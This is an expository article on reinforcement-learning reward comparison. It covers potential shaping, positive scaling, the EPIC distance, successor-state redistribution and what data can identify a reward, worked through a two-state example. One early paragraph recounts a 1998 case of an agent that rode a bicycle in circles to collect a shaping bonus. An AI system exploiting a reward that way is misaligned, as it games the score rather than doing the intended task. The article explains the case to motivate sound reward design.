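# Reward differences that remain after potential shaping and scaling are removed

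## Reward functions, potential shaping and canonical forms

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by numerical scores. The reward function is the rule that produces these scores. It represents the task, and an agent trained on a different reward function will generally learn different behaviour. A programmer can write down the reward function for a board game, but nobody knows how to do so for many other tasks, so researchers fit one to data, such as expert demonstrations or people's choices between pairs of behaviours. To check whether the fitted function is any good, they have to compare it with the true reward if a benchmark supplies it, or with a second fitted reward otherwise.

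Researchers usually test a learned reward function by training an agent on it and observing what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this often takes a lot of computation, cannot distinguish a bad reward from a failed training run, and only covers the environment used for the test. Comparing the values of two reward functions directly avoids the training, but can also mislead. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large positive constant can put it arbitrarily far from the original without changing which behaviour is best. Shrinking a reward and its negative towards zero brings them arbitrarily close together, even though they still rank behaviours in opposite orders. A useful comparison therefore has to identify and ignore the differences that don't affect behaviour.

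### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and reaches a successor state s'. The dynamics give the probability that each action in each state leads to each successor, and a separate distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward function R(s,a,s') gives the number the agent receives for that step. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

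Many authors let the reward depend only on s and a. This loses no generality within one environment, because averaging R(s,a,s') over the successor states gives a simpler reward that leaves each policy's expected return unchanged. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that the average depends on the dynamics, so the two rewards are interchangeable only in that environment. If the environment might change, the definition has to include the successor state.

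A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trajectory s0, a0, s1, a1, … is its discounted total reward, the sum of γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) over all t. J(π) is the expected return when the agent follows π.

A very small environment is enough to show all of this at work. It has two states, x and y, and two actions, a and b. The discount is 0.8, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. Every action, in either state, leads to x or y with probability 1/2. The base reward pays 1 for action a in x and 0 for everything else. Since no action affects where the agent goes next, the agent is in x with probability 1/2 at every step. If a policy takes action a in x with probability p, it earns p/2 per step on average, and

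J(π) = (p/2)(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = (p/2) · 5 = 2.5p.

What the policy does in y makes no difference.

Two rewards can produce "the same behaviour" in two senses. They may have the same optimal policies, which here are all those that always take action a in x. Or they may have the same policy ordering, the ranking of all policies by J, which also determines that p = 0.6 beats p = 0.5. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats these as separate equivalence relations. Rewards with the same policy ordering also have the same optimal policies, but the converse does not hold. Gleave and colleagues give a simple example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. An agent that can reach A goes there under both rewards, even though the learned reward ranks B and C incorrectly.

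A policy that is optimal in the sense of maximising J can still act badly in states it never visits. Skalse and Abate (2024) use a stricter definition, which requires a best action in every state. The two definitions agree in the two-state environment because the agent may start in either state.

### Potential shaping and positive scaling

People who train agents often add intermediate rewards to guide them towards a distant goal, but this can backfire. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus on each lap.

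Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the form of extra reward that avoids such accidents. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, its potential, to each state, and add to the reward of every transition

γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Potential shaping gives an agent a bonus for moving to a state of higher potential and takes the bonus away when the agent moves back. Ignoring discounting, the agent therefore gains no extra reward by going in a circle.

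To see that shaping leaves behaviour alone, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory. Over the first T steps they come to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s0).

The sum telescopes: each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As T grows, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s0) remains. Taking expectations over the random start state S0 gives

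J_shaped(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(S0)].

The policy does not affect where the agent starts, so potential shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. It therefore preserves the whole ordering of policies, including the set of optimal policies. The argument does not depend on the dynamics, so it holds in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. According to Klassen's slides, each policy's expected return from any state s drops by exactly Φ(s), so the actions available in s also keep their ranking.

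Potential shaping can change individual rewards a great deal. In the two-state environment, set Φ(x) = 5 and Φ(y) = 0. Taking action a in x, the only thing the base reward function rewards, now gives a reward of 0 if the agent lands in x and −4 if it lands in y. The largest reward, 4, is for moving from y to x. But J is 2.5p − 2.5, and the best policies do not change.

The shift is equal across policies because they all share one starting distribution. It can differ between single trajectories. With the potential above, those that start in x lose 5 and those that start in y lose nothing. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) therefore states the guarantee for distributions over trajectories with a common start-state distribution. Ignoring this condition can make equivalent rewards look different. Gleave and colleagues tried comparing rewards by correlating the returns of whole episodes,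 and on a simple task with random starts this put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own method, described below, put equivalent pairs on the same task less than 0.001 apart.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state. At γ = 0.8, adding 1 to every reward corresponds to a potential of −5 in every state and raises every J by 5.

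Multiplying a reward function by a constant λ > 0 multiplies every return, and therefore every J, by λ, so the ordering of policies does not change. The constant must be positive because zero would make all policies equal and a negative number would reverse the ordering.

Combining the two, Gleave and colleagues count rewards R1 and R2 as equivalent when

R2(s,a,s') = λR1(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

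for some λ > 0 and some bounded Φ. This is an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense, so it sorts all reward functions into non-overlapping classes. Two members of one class have the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics and wherever the agent starts.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that, for any additive change other than potential shaping, there is some environment and reward for which the change makes a suboptimal policy look best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extended this result to cases where certain facts about the dynamics are known. So a method that has to work under arbitrary dynamics cannot safely ignore any additive change other than potential shaping. In a particular environment, though, many other additive changes could still be harmless.

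### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues defined a distance between these classes called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first removes shaping by canonicalisation, which maps all rewards that differ only by shaping to one representative, the canonical form. It then compares the canonical forms by correlation, which does not depend on their scale.

The first stage needs a distribution over states and a distribution over actions, both of which the user chooses. Let S and S' be two independent draws from the state distribution and A a draw from the action distribution. The canonical form of R is

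C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

The formula is easier to read with one abbreviation. Let m(s) = E[R(s,A,S')], the average reward for leaving s when both the action and the landing place are random, and let M be the average of m over all states. Then

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

The middle two terms are potential shaping with m as the potential, and the last is a constant, which is also potential shaping. So C(R) is a shaped version of R and orders policies the same way.

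Now suppose someone had already shaped R with a potential Φ whose average over the state distribution is F. Each term of the formula changes:

- R(s,a,s') changes by γΦ(s') − Φ(s).
- γm(s') changes by γ²F − γΦ(s').
- −m(s) changes by −γF + Φ(s).
- −γM changes by −γ²F + γF.

The four changes add up to zero, so the shaped reward and the original have the same canonical form. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, write what remains before the last cancellation as γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')], which is zero because S and S' have the same distribution. Even if it were not zero, it would be the same for every transition, and the second stage ignores constants. Gleave and colleagues therefore drop the fourth term when they estimate the distance from samples.

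The formula does not use the dynamics. S' is drawn from the chosen state distribution, whether or not action A could take the agent there. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment.

For the second stage the user picks a coverage distribution, the distribution over transitions on which to compare the two rewards. Let ρ be the Pearson correlation between C(R1) and C(R2) over transitions drawn from it. The EPIC distance is

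D(R1,R2) = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This is the Pearson distance. It is 0 when the canonical forms are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when one is a negative multiple of the other, up to an added constant. Multiplying either reward by a positive number does not change ρ, so scaling has no effect on the distance. Skalse and colleagues describe the same calculation geometrically, as half the straight-line distance between the canonical forms after each is divided by its length. This description assumes the same distributions in both stages. Gleave and colleagues allow different ones, but some of their theoretical results then no longer hold. Two different rewards can be at distance 0, so EPIC is strictly speaking a pseudometric. Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the regret from optimising one reward in place of the other.

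### The two-state example in canonical form

With uniform distributions over states and actions, the base reward has m(x) = 1/2, m(y) = 0 and M = 1/4. When action a in state x leads back to x, the canonical value is 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.7. The other canonical values are calculated in the same way.

| Transition | Base reward | Shaped with Φ(x) = 5, Φ(y) = 0 | Canonical form of both |
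|---|---|---|---|
| action a in x, landing in x | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| action a in x, landing in y | 1 | −4 | 0.3 |
| action b in x, landing in x | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |
| action b in x, landing in y | 0 | −5 | −0.7 |
| either action in y, landing in x | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| either action in y, landing in y | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

With uniform coverage over the eight transitions, the raw base reward and its shaped version have a correlation of −1/3. Their Pearson distance is therefore 0.82, which is closer to the value for opposite rewards (1) than for identical ones (0). Their canonical forms are identical, so their EPIC distance is 0, which is correct because the two rewards differ only by potential shaping.

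Two further rewards have the same policy ordering, yet the EPIC distance between them is 0.49. The first is the negative of the base reward, so it gives −1 for action a in x. The second gives 1 for action b in x and 0 otherwise. Their expected returns are −2.5p and 2.5 − 2.5p, respectively, which differ only by a constant.

The gap comes from the landing states, not from the choice of distributions, because the dynamics of this environment do produce a random landing place. The canonical form of the reward for action b is 0.4 higher than the canonical form of the negative on every transition into x, and 0.4 lower on every transition into y. The agent is equally likely to land in x or y whatever its policy, so the two amounts cancel in expectation for every state and action. This difference is an instance of successor-state redistribution, and neither shaping nor scaling can undo it.

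## How much of a reward function shaping and scaling leave undecided

Successor-state redistribution changes how an action's reward depends on the next state, while keeping the action's expected reward under the dynamics the same. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and successor-state redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions in which the agent can reach every state.

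The "if" half is easy to prove. Shaping and scaling preserve the ordering of policies, and redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected return J, because J is an expectation. The "only if" half is harder to prove. If two rewards rank all policies alike, they differ only by some combination of these three operations, however different they look.

Of the two rewards at EPIC distance 0.49, one gives −1 for action a in x and the other gives 1 for action b in x. After shaping with Φ(x) = −3 and Φ(y) = −2, the first gives on average 0 for action a in x, 1 for action b in x and 0 for either action in y, exactly like the second. The two then differ only by the 0.4 moved between next states.

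Shaping depends on the discount and redistribution depends on the dynamics, but neither they nor scaling depends on the starting distribution. So, as Skalse and Abate point out in their 2024 paper, two rewards that order policies the same way for one starting distribution do so for every starting distribution.

### Why no other change preserves the ordering

The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

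d_π(s,a) = Σ γ^t P(S_t = s, A_t = a), summed over all t.

Let r(s,a) be the expected reward E[R(s,a,S')] for taking action a in state s. Then

J(π) = Σ d_π(s,a) r(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

This is the dot product of two lists of |S||A| numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The policy affects only the first list, and the reward affects only the second. Two rewards have the same r exactly when they differ only by redistribution.

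In the two-state environment, the discounted visits to each state add up to 2.5. A policy that takes action a with probability p in x and q in y therefore has the four counts 2.5p, 2.5(1 − p), 2.5q and 2.5(1 − q). The base reward r is 1 for taking a in x and 0 otherwise, so J = 2.5p, as before.

These four counts vary in only two dimensions, because p and q determine them all. In general a policy has |A| − 1 free probabilities in each state, and Skalse and Abate show that the occupancy measures fill a region of exactly |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Their argument has two parts:

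- The region has no more dimensions than that. If a potential averages zero over the starting states, shaping with it leaves every J unchanged, so the resulting change in r must be perpendicular to every occupancy measure. Such potentials supply |S| − 1 independent changes, which confines the measures to |S||A| − |S| + 1 dimensions. One more dimension goes because every policy's counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 in the example.
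- The region has no fewer dimensions. Take the policies that give every action some chance in every state. Dividing d_π(s,a) by the total count for s recovers the probability of a in s, so no two of these policies share an occupancy measure. By a theorem of topology, invariance of domain, a continuous map that keeps distinct points distinct cannot squash such a set into fewer dimensions.

Suppose two rewards give every policy the same J. The difference between their lists r must then be perpendicular to every occupancy measure, and the differences that satisfy this form a space of |S| − 1 dimensions. Shaping with a zero-average potential produces |S| − 1 dimensions of such differences, which is all of them. The two rewards therefore differ by shaping and redistribution.

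Now suppose we know only that the two rewards rank the policies the same way. Each J is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so policies that tie under a reward have occupancy measures on the same flat slice of the region, and these slices are parallel. Because the rankings match, both functions have the same slices and increase in the same direction, so they can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Scaling can account for the factor and shaping for the constant, which reduces the problem to the case of equal J.

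The proof also shows why the agent must be able to reach every state. If no policy reaches a state, all its counts are zero, so the rewards for leaving it can take any value without affecting J.

### Counting the dimensions

A reward function assigns one number to each combination of state, action and successor state, so it has |S|²|A| entries. Skalse and Abate count how many dimensions each harmless change takes up. Shaping takes up |S|, one for each state's potential. Redistribution takes up |S||A|(|S| − 1), because each state and action has |S| rewards, one per successor state, and only their average must stay the same.

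The two counts can be added because only the zero change is both a redistribution and a shaping. Redistribution leaves the expected return from every state unchanged, whereas shaping lowers the expected return from s by Φ(s), so a change that is both must have Φ(s) = 0 everywhere. Subtracting both counts from the total leaves |S|(|A| − 1), which is also the dimension of the set of occupancy measures.

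| | 2 states, 2 actions | 32 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 8 | 4,096 |
| Removed by potential shaping | 2 | 32 |
| Changed only by redistribution | 4 | 3,968 |
| Left to determine the policy ordering | 2 | 96 |

The two numbers that matter in the two-state environment are the average reward for action a minus that for action b in state x, and the same difference in state y. For the base reward, they are 1 and 0.

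With 32 states and 4 actions, removing potential shaping eliminates less than 1% of the reward function's dimensions. Of the 4,064 that remain, nearly 98% are redistribution, which has no effect on how the reward ranks policies. Scaling removes only the overall size of the 96 numbers that do affect the ranking, leaving their 95 independent ratios. Redistribution accounts for 1 − 1/|S| of all dimensions, so its share grows with the number of states, from 97% for 32 states to 99.9% for 1,000.

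The count of 3,968 dimensions shows how much room there is for harmless differences that shaping and scaling cannot remove. It does not measure how far apart two particular rewards are, since they could differ only slightly in each of those directions, or not at all.

It also assumes that the reward can depend on the successor state. Skalse and Abate note that Ng and Russell (2000) and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assumed it does not when they analysed how far behaviour reveals a reward, and so missed this part of the problem. If the reward depends only on s and a, it has |S||A| entries, or 128 in the larger example, and redistribution by itself cannot change it.

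Shaping and scaling are still not sufficient when rewards cannot depend on the next state. Ordinary shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which usually does depend on the next state. Replacing this amount with its average, γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s), keeps the reward within the restricted class for any potential. As Skalse and Abate point out, this averaged shaping combines shaping with redistribution. It accounts for 32 of the 128 dimensions, whereas ordinary shaping that stays within the class can only add a constant, which accounts for one and leaves the other 31. The pair at EPIC distance 0.49 illustrates this, since neither reward depends on the next state.

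### Three nested kinds of equivalence

The table below lists three ways in which rewards can be equivalent. Equality up to shaping and scaling is the strictest, and each relation implies the next. The last column gives the number of independent directions in which a reward can change without breaking the relation, for 32 states and 4 actions. The count includes scaling as one direction and assumes that the reward does not rank all policies equally.

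| Relation between two rewards | Changes that preserve it | What it depends on | Free directions, of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal up to shaping and scaling | Potential shaping, positive scaling | Discount | 33 |
| Same policy ordering in this environment | The same two, plus redistribution | Discount and dynamics | 4,001 |
| Same optimal policies in this environment | Any change that keeps the set of best actions in every state | Discount and dynamics | 4,096 if each state has a single best action |

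Two rewards can have the same policy ordering under all dynamics and still not be equal up to shaping and scaling. Skalse and Abate give an example that fits the two-state environment. One reward is 1 if action a in x leads back to x and 0.5 if it leads to y. The other gives 0.5 and 1 for these transitions, and both are 0 for all others. Under any dynamics, both rewards rank policies by how often they take action a in x, with later occasions discounted. The expected reward for each occasion depends on the dynamics but is positive under both rewards. However, no single scaling factor works for all dynamics, and shaping cannot remove the difference.

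This is compatible with Ng and colleagues' result that only potential shaping is safe in every environment. They considered a fixed amount added to any reward, whereas the change here only has to work for one reward.

Grouping rewards by their optimal policies instead of their policy ordering loses much more information. In the two-state environment, the best action in each state is a, b or either, so there are only nine possible sets of optimal policies. In general there are (2^|A| − 1)^|S|, or about 4 × 10^37 for 32 states and 4 actions. Skalse and Abate contrast this finite number with the uncountably many classes of rewards that share a policy ordering.

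The base reward is an exception. Under it, a is the best action in x, and the two actions are tied in y. Any other reward with those best actions scores policies only by how often they choose a in x, so it ranks all policies the same way. The agreement disappears once the choice in y matters too. Suppose one reward gives 1 for choosing a in x and 0.1 for choosing a in y, and another gives 0.1 and 1. Both make a the best action everywhere, but they disagree about which state is the worse place to choose b. Skalse and Abate prove that pairs like this exist in every environment except those with one state and two actions.

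### What unlimited data can and cannot determine

These differences matter more because learning methods don't always recover the true reward up to shaping and scaling. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines how much can be learned about a reward from unlimited data of several kinds. If two rewards would produce the same data, no amount of it is enough to distinguish them, and a learning algorithm may return either, depending on its biases.

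Two of the data sources come from watching an agent act. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses better actions more often, taking action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA(s,a)). Here A(s,a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting optimally, minus the best expected return available from s. The larger β is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action. A maximum-entropy agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably.

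The other sources are people's judgements of trajectories. In the noisy version, a person compares two trajectories with returns G1 and G2 and prefers the second with probability

exp(βG2) / (exp(βG1) + exp(βG2)).

A person comparing two trajectories or fragments of trajectories is more likely to make a mistake when their returns are close. Fragments can start anywhere and last any number of steps, while whole trajectories begin at a starting state. Preferences between lotteries are another source of data. Here a person chooses between two probability distributions over whole trajectories according to their expected returns.

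| Data in unlimited supply | What remains undetermined | Directions left open, of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy agent | Potential shaping and redistribution | 4,000 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards on impossible transitions | 0 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping whose potential is the same in all starting states; rewards on transitions the agent cannot reach | 1 |
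| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | The same as for whole trajectories, plus positive scaling | 2 |

The last column again uses 32 states and 4 actions, and assumes that every transition is possible and the agent may start in any state. If the agent always starts in the same state, the last two figures rise to 32 and 33.

Behaviour leaves so much open because an agent chooses between actions by their expected consequences. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in s and then following a given policy. It satisfies

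Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Q(S',A')],

where S' is the landing state and A' the policy's next action. Anyone who knows all the Q-values can solve this equation for r, and anyone who knows r can compute the Q-values. But r is only an average over landing places, so nothing computed from the Q-values can reveal how a reward varies among them. Skalse and colleagues show that the same holds for optimal Q-values and for the version that maximum-entropy agents use, which is why redistribution goes undetected in both kinds of behaviour.

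Comparisons of fragments do not have this limitation, because the person sees where the agent landed. Suppose action a in x gives a reward of 2 for landing in x and 0 for landing in y, instead of 1 in both cases. The average reward is still 1, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes action a in x 73% of the time under either reward function. Now suppose a noisy judge, also with β = 1, compares that single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of 0. Under the base reward, the judge prefers the step 73% of the time, wherever it ends. Under the alternative, the judge prefers the step 88% of the time if it ends in x and 50% of the time if it ends in y.

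The same comparison recovers the exact reward for any possible transition. If the judge prefers the step with probability P, then

R(s,a,s') = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this result relies on very flexible comparisons, including some with an empty fragment. Without comparisons to an empty fragment, comparing single steps with each other still reveals every difference between their rewards. Only an added constant remains undetermined, and redistribution is still detectable.

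Whole trajectories also include the states that actions lead to, so comparing trajectories exposes redistribution too. These comparisons cannot reveal shaping that changes all returns by the same amount, which happens when every starting state has the same potential. Preferences between lotteries over trajectories differ from behaviour, even though a policy also produces a probability distribution over trajectories. Under a policy, the dynamics fix the odds of each next state, whereas someone designing lotteries can choose other odds, and can offer a trajectory that certainly lands in x against one that certainly lands in y.

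Noise makes the comparisons more informative, because the frequency of mistakes shows how large a difference is. A judge who never makes mistakes reveals only which fragment is better. In some environments, any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero would leave this judge's comparisons the same. The comparisons might show, for example, that one outcome is worth more than another and that both are worth more than nothing, but not whether getting the second outcome for certain is better than an even chance of getting the first or nothing. Skalse and colleagues find that noise-free comparisons of fragments are not always enough to compute an optimal policy, because an agent in a random environment may need to make such choices.

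A reward learned from behaviour can rank all policies correctly and still differ from the true reward in thousands of directions that shaping and scaling do not account for. If a reward learned from comparisons differs from the true one by redistributing reward among the possible next states, that is a sign of too little data or a wrong model of the judge, since unlimited data of the assumed kind would rule out such a difference.

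Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources always narrows down the reward further than either does alone if each is affected by some reward change that does not affect the other. Q-values and the exact returns of whole trajectories meet this condition. Shaping changes Q-values but does not always change returns, and redistribution changes returns but not Q-values. Because no change is both shaping and redistribution, as shown earlier, Q-values and returns together leave only the rewards on transitions the agent cannot reach undetermined.

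All of these results assume that the learning algorithm correctly models how the data were generated. Skalse and Abate examined what happens when an algorithm's Boltzmann-rational model of the agent is wrong. If only the value of β is wrong, the algorithm learns a rescaled reward, which still orders policies correctly. They proved that this is the only kind of error about the agent's behaviour for which the correct ordering is guaranteed.

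## Moving reward between successor states

Successor-state redistribution keeps every expected reward the same, so it is equivalent to adding a function Z(s,a,s') whose expected value over s' is zero for every state s and action a. The sum of two such functions also has this property, so several redistributions in a row are equivalent to a single redistribution. Subtracting Z reverses the redistribution.

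The transition probabilities determine how much one reward must fall when another rises. If an action leads to x with probability 0.9 and to y with probability 0.1, then raising the reward for landing in x by 1 requires lowering the reward for landing in y by 9 to keep the expected reward the same. In the two-state environment, both successor states are equally likely, so the two changes are equal in size. Let R_k be the reward that gives 1 + k when action a in x leads back to x, 1 − k when it leads to y, and 0 for everything else. The base reward is R_0, and every R_k is a redistribution of it.

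### Why the Q-values stay the same

The earlier equation for a policy's Q-values, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Q(S',A')], is called the Bellman equation. It depends on the reward only through the average r(s,a), and it has only one solution. If two functions both satisfied it, subtracting one equation from the other would cancel the reward term, so the largest gap between the functions would be at most γ times itself. This is only possible if the gap is zero. Rewards with the same averages therefore have the same Q-values for every policy.

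Skalse and colleagues showed that the Q-values for a policy also determine these averages. So if two rewards give the same Q-values for one policy, they have the same averages, and therefore the same Q-values for every other policy.

In the two-state environment, let V(x) and V(y) be the expected returns from each state under some policy. Then under R_k

Q(x,a) = ½[1 + k + 0.8V(x)] + ½[1 − k + 0.8V(y)] = 1 + 0.4[V(x) + V(y)],

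and k has dropped out. If the policy takes a in x with probability p, V(x) is 3p and V(y) is 2p, so Q(x,a) is 1 + 2p and the other three Q-values are 2p. Shaping shifts these numbers and scaling multiplies them, but redistribution leaves them exactly as they were.

Many learning algorithms estimate Q-values directly, which implicitly replaces R(s,a,s') with its average, as Ma and Yu (2018) point out in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. A large k makes individual rewards noisier, so learning may take longer, but the values it converges to don't depend on k. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same replacement for agents that must keep their expected costs within limits. It gives a practical reason to still write rewards in terms of the successor state: people often don't know the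 transition probabilities and may find it easier to say what each outcome is worth.

### Why no potential can undo it

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which does not depend on the action. If two actions taken in x lead to the same state, shaping changes their rewards by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Under R_k, action a earns 1 + k more than action b when both lead to x, and 1 − k more when both lead to y. Under the base reward, a earns 1 more in both cases. Scaling the base reward by λ changes both differences to λ, so it can match R_k only if λ equals both 1 + k and 1 − k, which requires k = 0.

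This argument fails for a redistribution that treats all actions alike, such as one that adds k to the reward whenever the agent lands in x and subtracts k whenever it lands in y. Such a redistribution is still not shaping, because only the zero change is both, as shown earlier. It does resemble shaping more closely, since it depends only on where the agent goes.

That result depends on discounting. Suppose γ = 1 and the agent starts in a state where every action tosses a fair coin, after which it stays in "heads" or "tails" forever. Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, 1 in heads and −1 in tails adds 1 to the reward for moving to heads, subtracts 1 from the reward for moving to tails, and changes nothing afterwards. This change is also a redistribution.

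### What happens to the EPIC distance

EPIC's canonical form starts from m(s), the average reward for leaving s. With uniform distributions, k cancels out of that average just as it does in the Bellman equation, so m(x) is still 1/2 and m(y) is still 0. EPIC therefore applies the same shaping to every R_k, and

C(R_k) = C(R_0) + kh,

where h is 1 when action a in x leads to x, −1 when it leads to y, and 0 otherwise. The two canonical values for action a in x become 0.7 + k and 0.3 − k, and the other six don't change.

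The canonical values add up to zero for every k, so the correlation with the base reward depends on only three sums over the eight transitions:

- The squares of C(R_0) add up to 0.49 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.49 + 4(0.04) = 1.32.
- The products of C(R_0) and h add up to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- The squares of h add up to 2.

This gives

ρ(k) = (1.32 + 0.4k) / √(1.32(1.32 + 0.8k + 2k²)).

At k = 1, the correlation ρ is 1.72/2.33 = 0.74, and the EPIC distance √((1 − ρ)/2) is 0.36. At k = 10, the correlation is 0.32 and the distance is 0.58. As k grows, the correlation approaches 0.4/√2.64, or about 0.25, and the distance approaches 0.61, compared with 0.71 for two uncorrelated rewards.

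| k | Reward for a in x, landing in x / in y | J | Pearson distance from base, raw rewards | EPIC distance from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9 / 11 | 2.5p | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| −1 | 0 / 2 | 2.5p | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 / 1 | 2.5p | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 / 0 | 2.5p | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 11 / −9 | 2.5p | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 101 / −99 | 2.5p | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Canonicalisation brings R_1 closer to the base reward but moves R_−1 further away, although both lead to the same behaviour. This happens because removing shaping adds γm(s') to each reward, which makes landing in x worth 0.4 more than landing in y even in the canonical form of the base reward. A positive k widens that gap, and a negative k narrows or reverses it.

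None of this comes from poor coverage. Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that includes all plausible transitions, and here all eight are possible. A random agent experiences them equally often, so uniform coverage matches the environment exactly, as do the uniform distributions that EPIC uses for the canonical form. Dropping one of the two altered transitions from the comparison wouldn't help, because the other would still be changed.

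The correlation gives variation between successor states the same weight as variation between actions. At k = 10, the squares of the canonical form add up to 209.32, of which the term 2k² supplies 200. Dividing R_k by k doesn't affect the distance, and as k grows the result approaches h, under which every policy has an expected return of zero. Yet at any finite k, R_k ranks all policies exactly as the base reward does. A reward learned from behaviour could have any value of k. The STARC metrics of Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by removing redistribution along with shaping.

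### Deterministic dynamics and simpler rewards

If an action has only one possible outcome, the reward for that outcome is the average, which redistribution must preserve. Under deterministic dynamics, redistribution can therefore only change the rewards for impossible transitions. More generally, if an action has n possible successors, there are n − 1 independent ways to move reward among them.

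Even nearly deterministic dynamics allow large changes in reward to be offset between successor states. If action a in x led to x 99% of the time and to y 1% of the time, raising the reward for landing in x by 1 would offset lowering the reward for landing in y by 99. The rarer an outcome is, the less the other rewards have to change to offset a given change in its reward, and if the outcome is impossible, they don't have to change.

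The other boundary case is a reward that depends only on the state, R(s), or on the state and action, R(s,a). Redistribution alone cannot change such a reward, so the Q-values determine it completely, as Skalse and colleagues note.

They also conclude that, for such rewards, the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent leaves the same things undetermined as noisy comparisons of trajectories do. This does not hold in random environments. Of the two rewards at EPIC distance 0.49, the first gives −1 for action a in x and the second gives 1 for action b in x. A Boltzmann-rational agent behaves identically under both, because in each case a is worse than b by 1 in x and the actions tie in y. But noisy comparisons between a trajectory that stays in x, always taking b, and one that stays in y would distinguish the rewards, because the returns are 0 and 0 under the first reward but 5 and 0 under the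 second. In their later paper, Skalse and Abate explain that the error comes from restricting shaping and redistribution separately to this simpler class, which misses the changes that combine them.

The same thing happens if we rewrite the environment so that rewards no longer depend on the successor state. Ma and Yu do this by turning each transition into a state, so that the agent's state records its previous state, its action and the state it reached. They then give the reward for a transition one step later, for being in the corresponding new state, and divide it by γ to make up for the delay.

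In these terms, changing R_0 into R_k adds k/γ to the reward in the state "took a in x, landed in x" and subtracts k/γ from the reward in "took a in x, landed in y". This is not redistribution, because the rewards do not depend on the next state. It is averaged shaping, with a potential Φ that is −k/γ in the first of these states, k/γ in the second and 0 elsewhere. The average of Φ after any action is zero, so the averaged shaping γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s) equals −Φ(s), which is exactly the change from R_0 to R_k. Ordinary shaping with this potential would also add γΦ(s'), which depends on the next state. The difference is still harmless, and ordinary shaping and scaling still can't remove it, but it now takes the form of averaged shaping instead of redistribution.

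### Agents that care about risk

Redistribution preserves the mean of the return but not its spread. Consider the policy that always takes a in x, for which V(x) = 3 and V(y) = 2. Its return under R_k has variance

0.25 + [(k + 0.4)² + 0.16] / 0.72.

The 0.25 comes from the random starting state. The bracket contains the variance added each time the agent leaves x and each time it leaves y, and the division by 0.72 accounts for discounting and for how often the agent is in each state. The mean return is 2.5 for every k. The standard deviation is 0.83 under the base reward, 1.79 at k = 1 and 12.3 at k = 10.

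Moving reward between successor states in this way doesn't affect the choices of an agent that maximises expected return, but it can affect an agent that scores policies by their mean return minus half the standard deviation. Always taking b in x returns exactly 0 every time, so it scores 0. Always taking a scores 2.1 under the base reward and −3.6 at k = 10, so the agent's preference between these two policies reverses, at a k of about 3.8.

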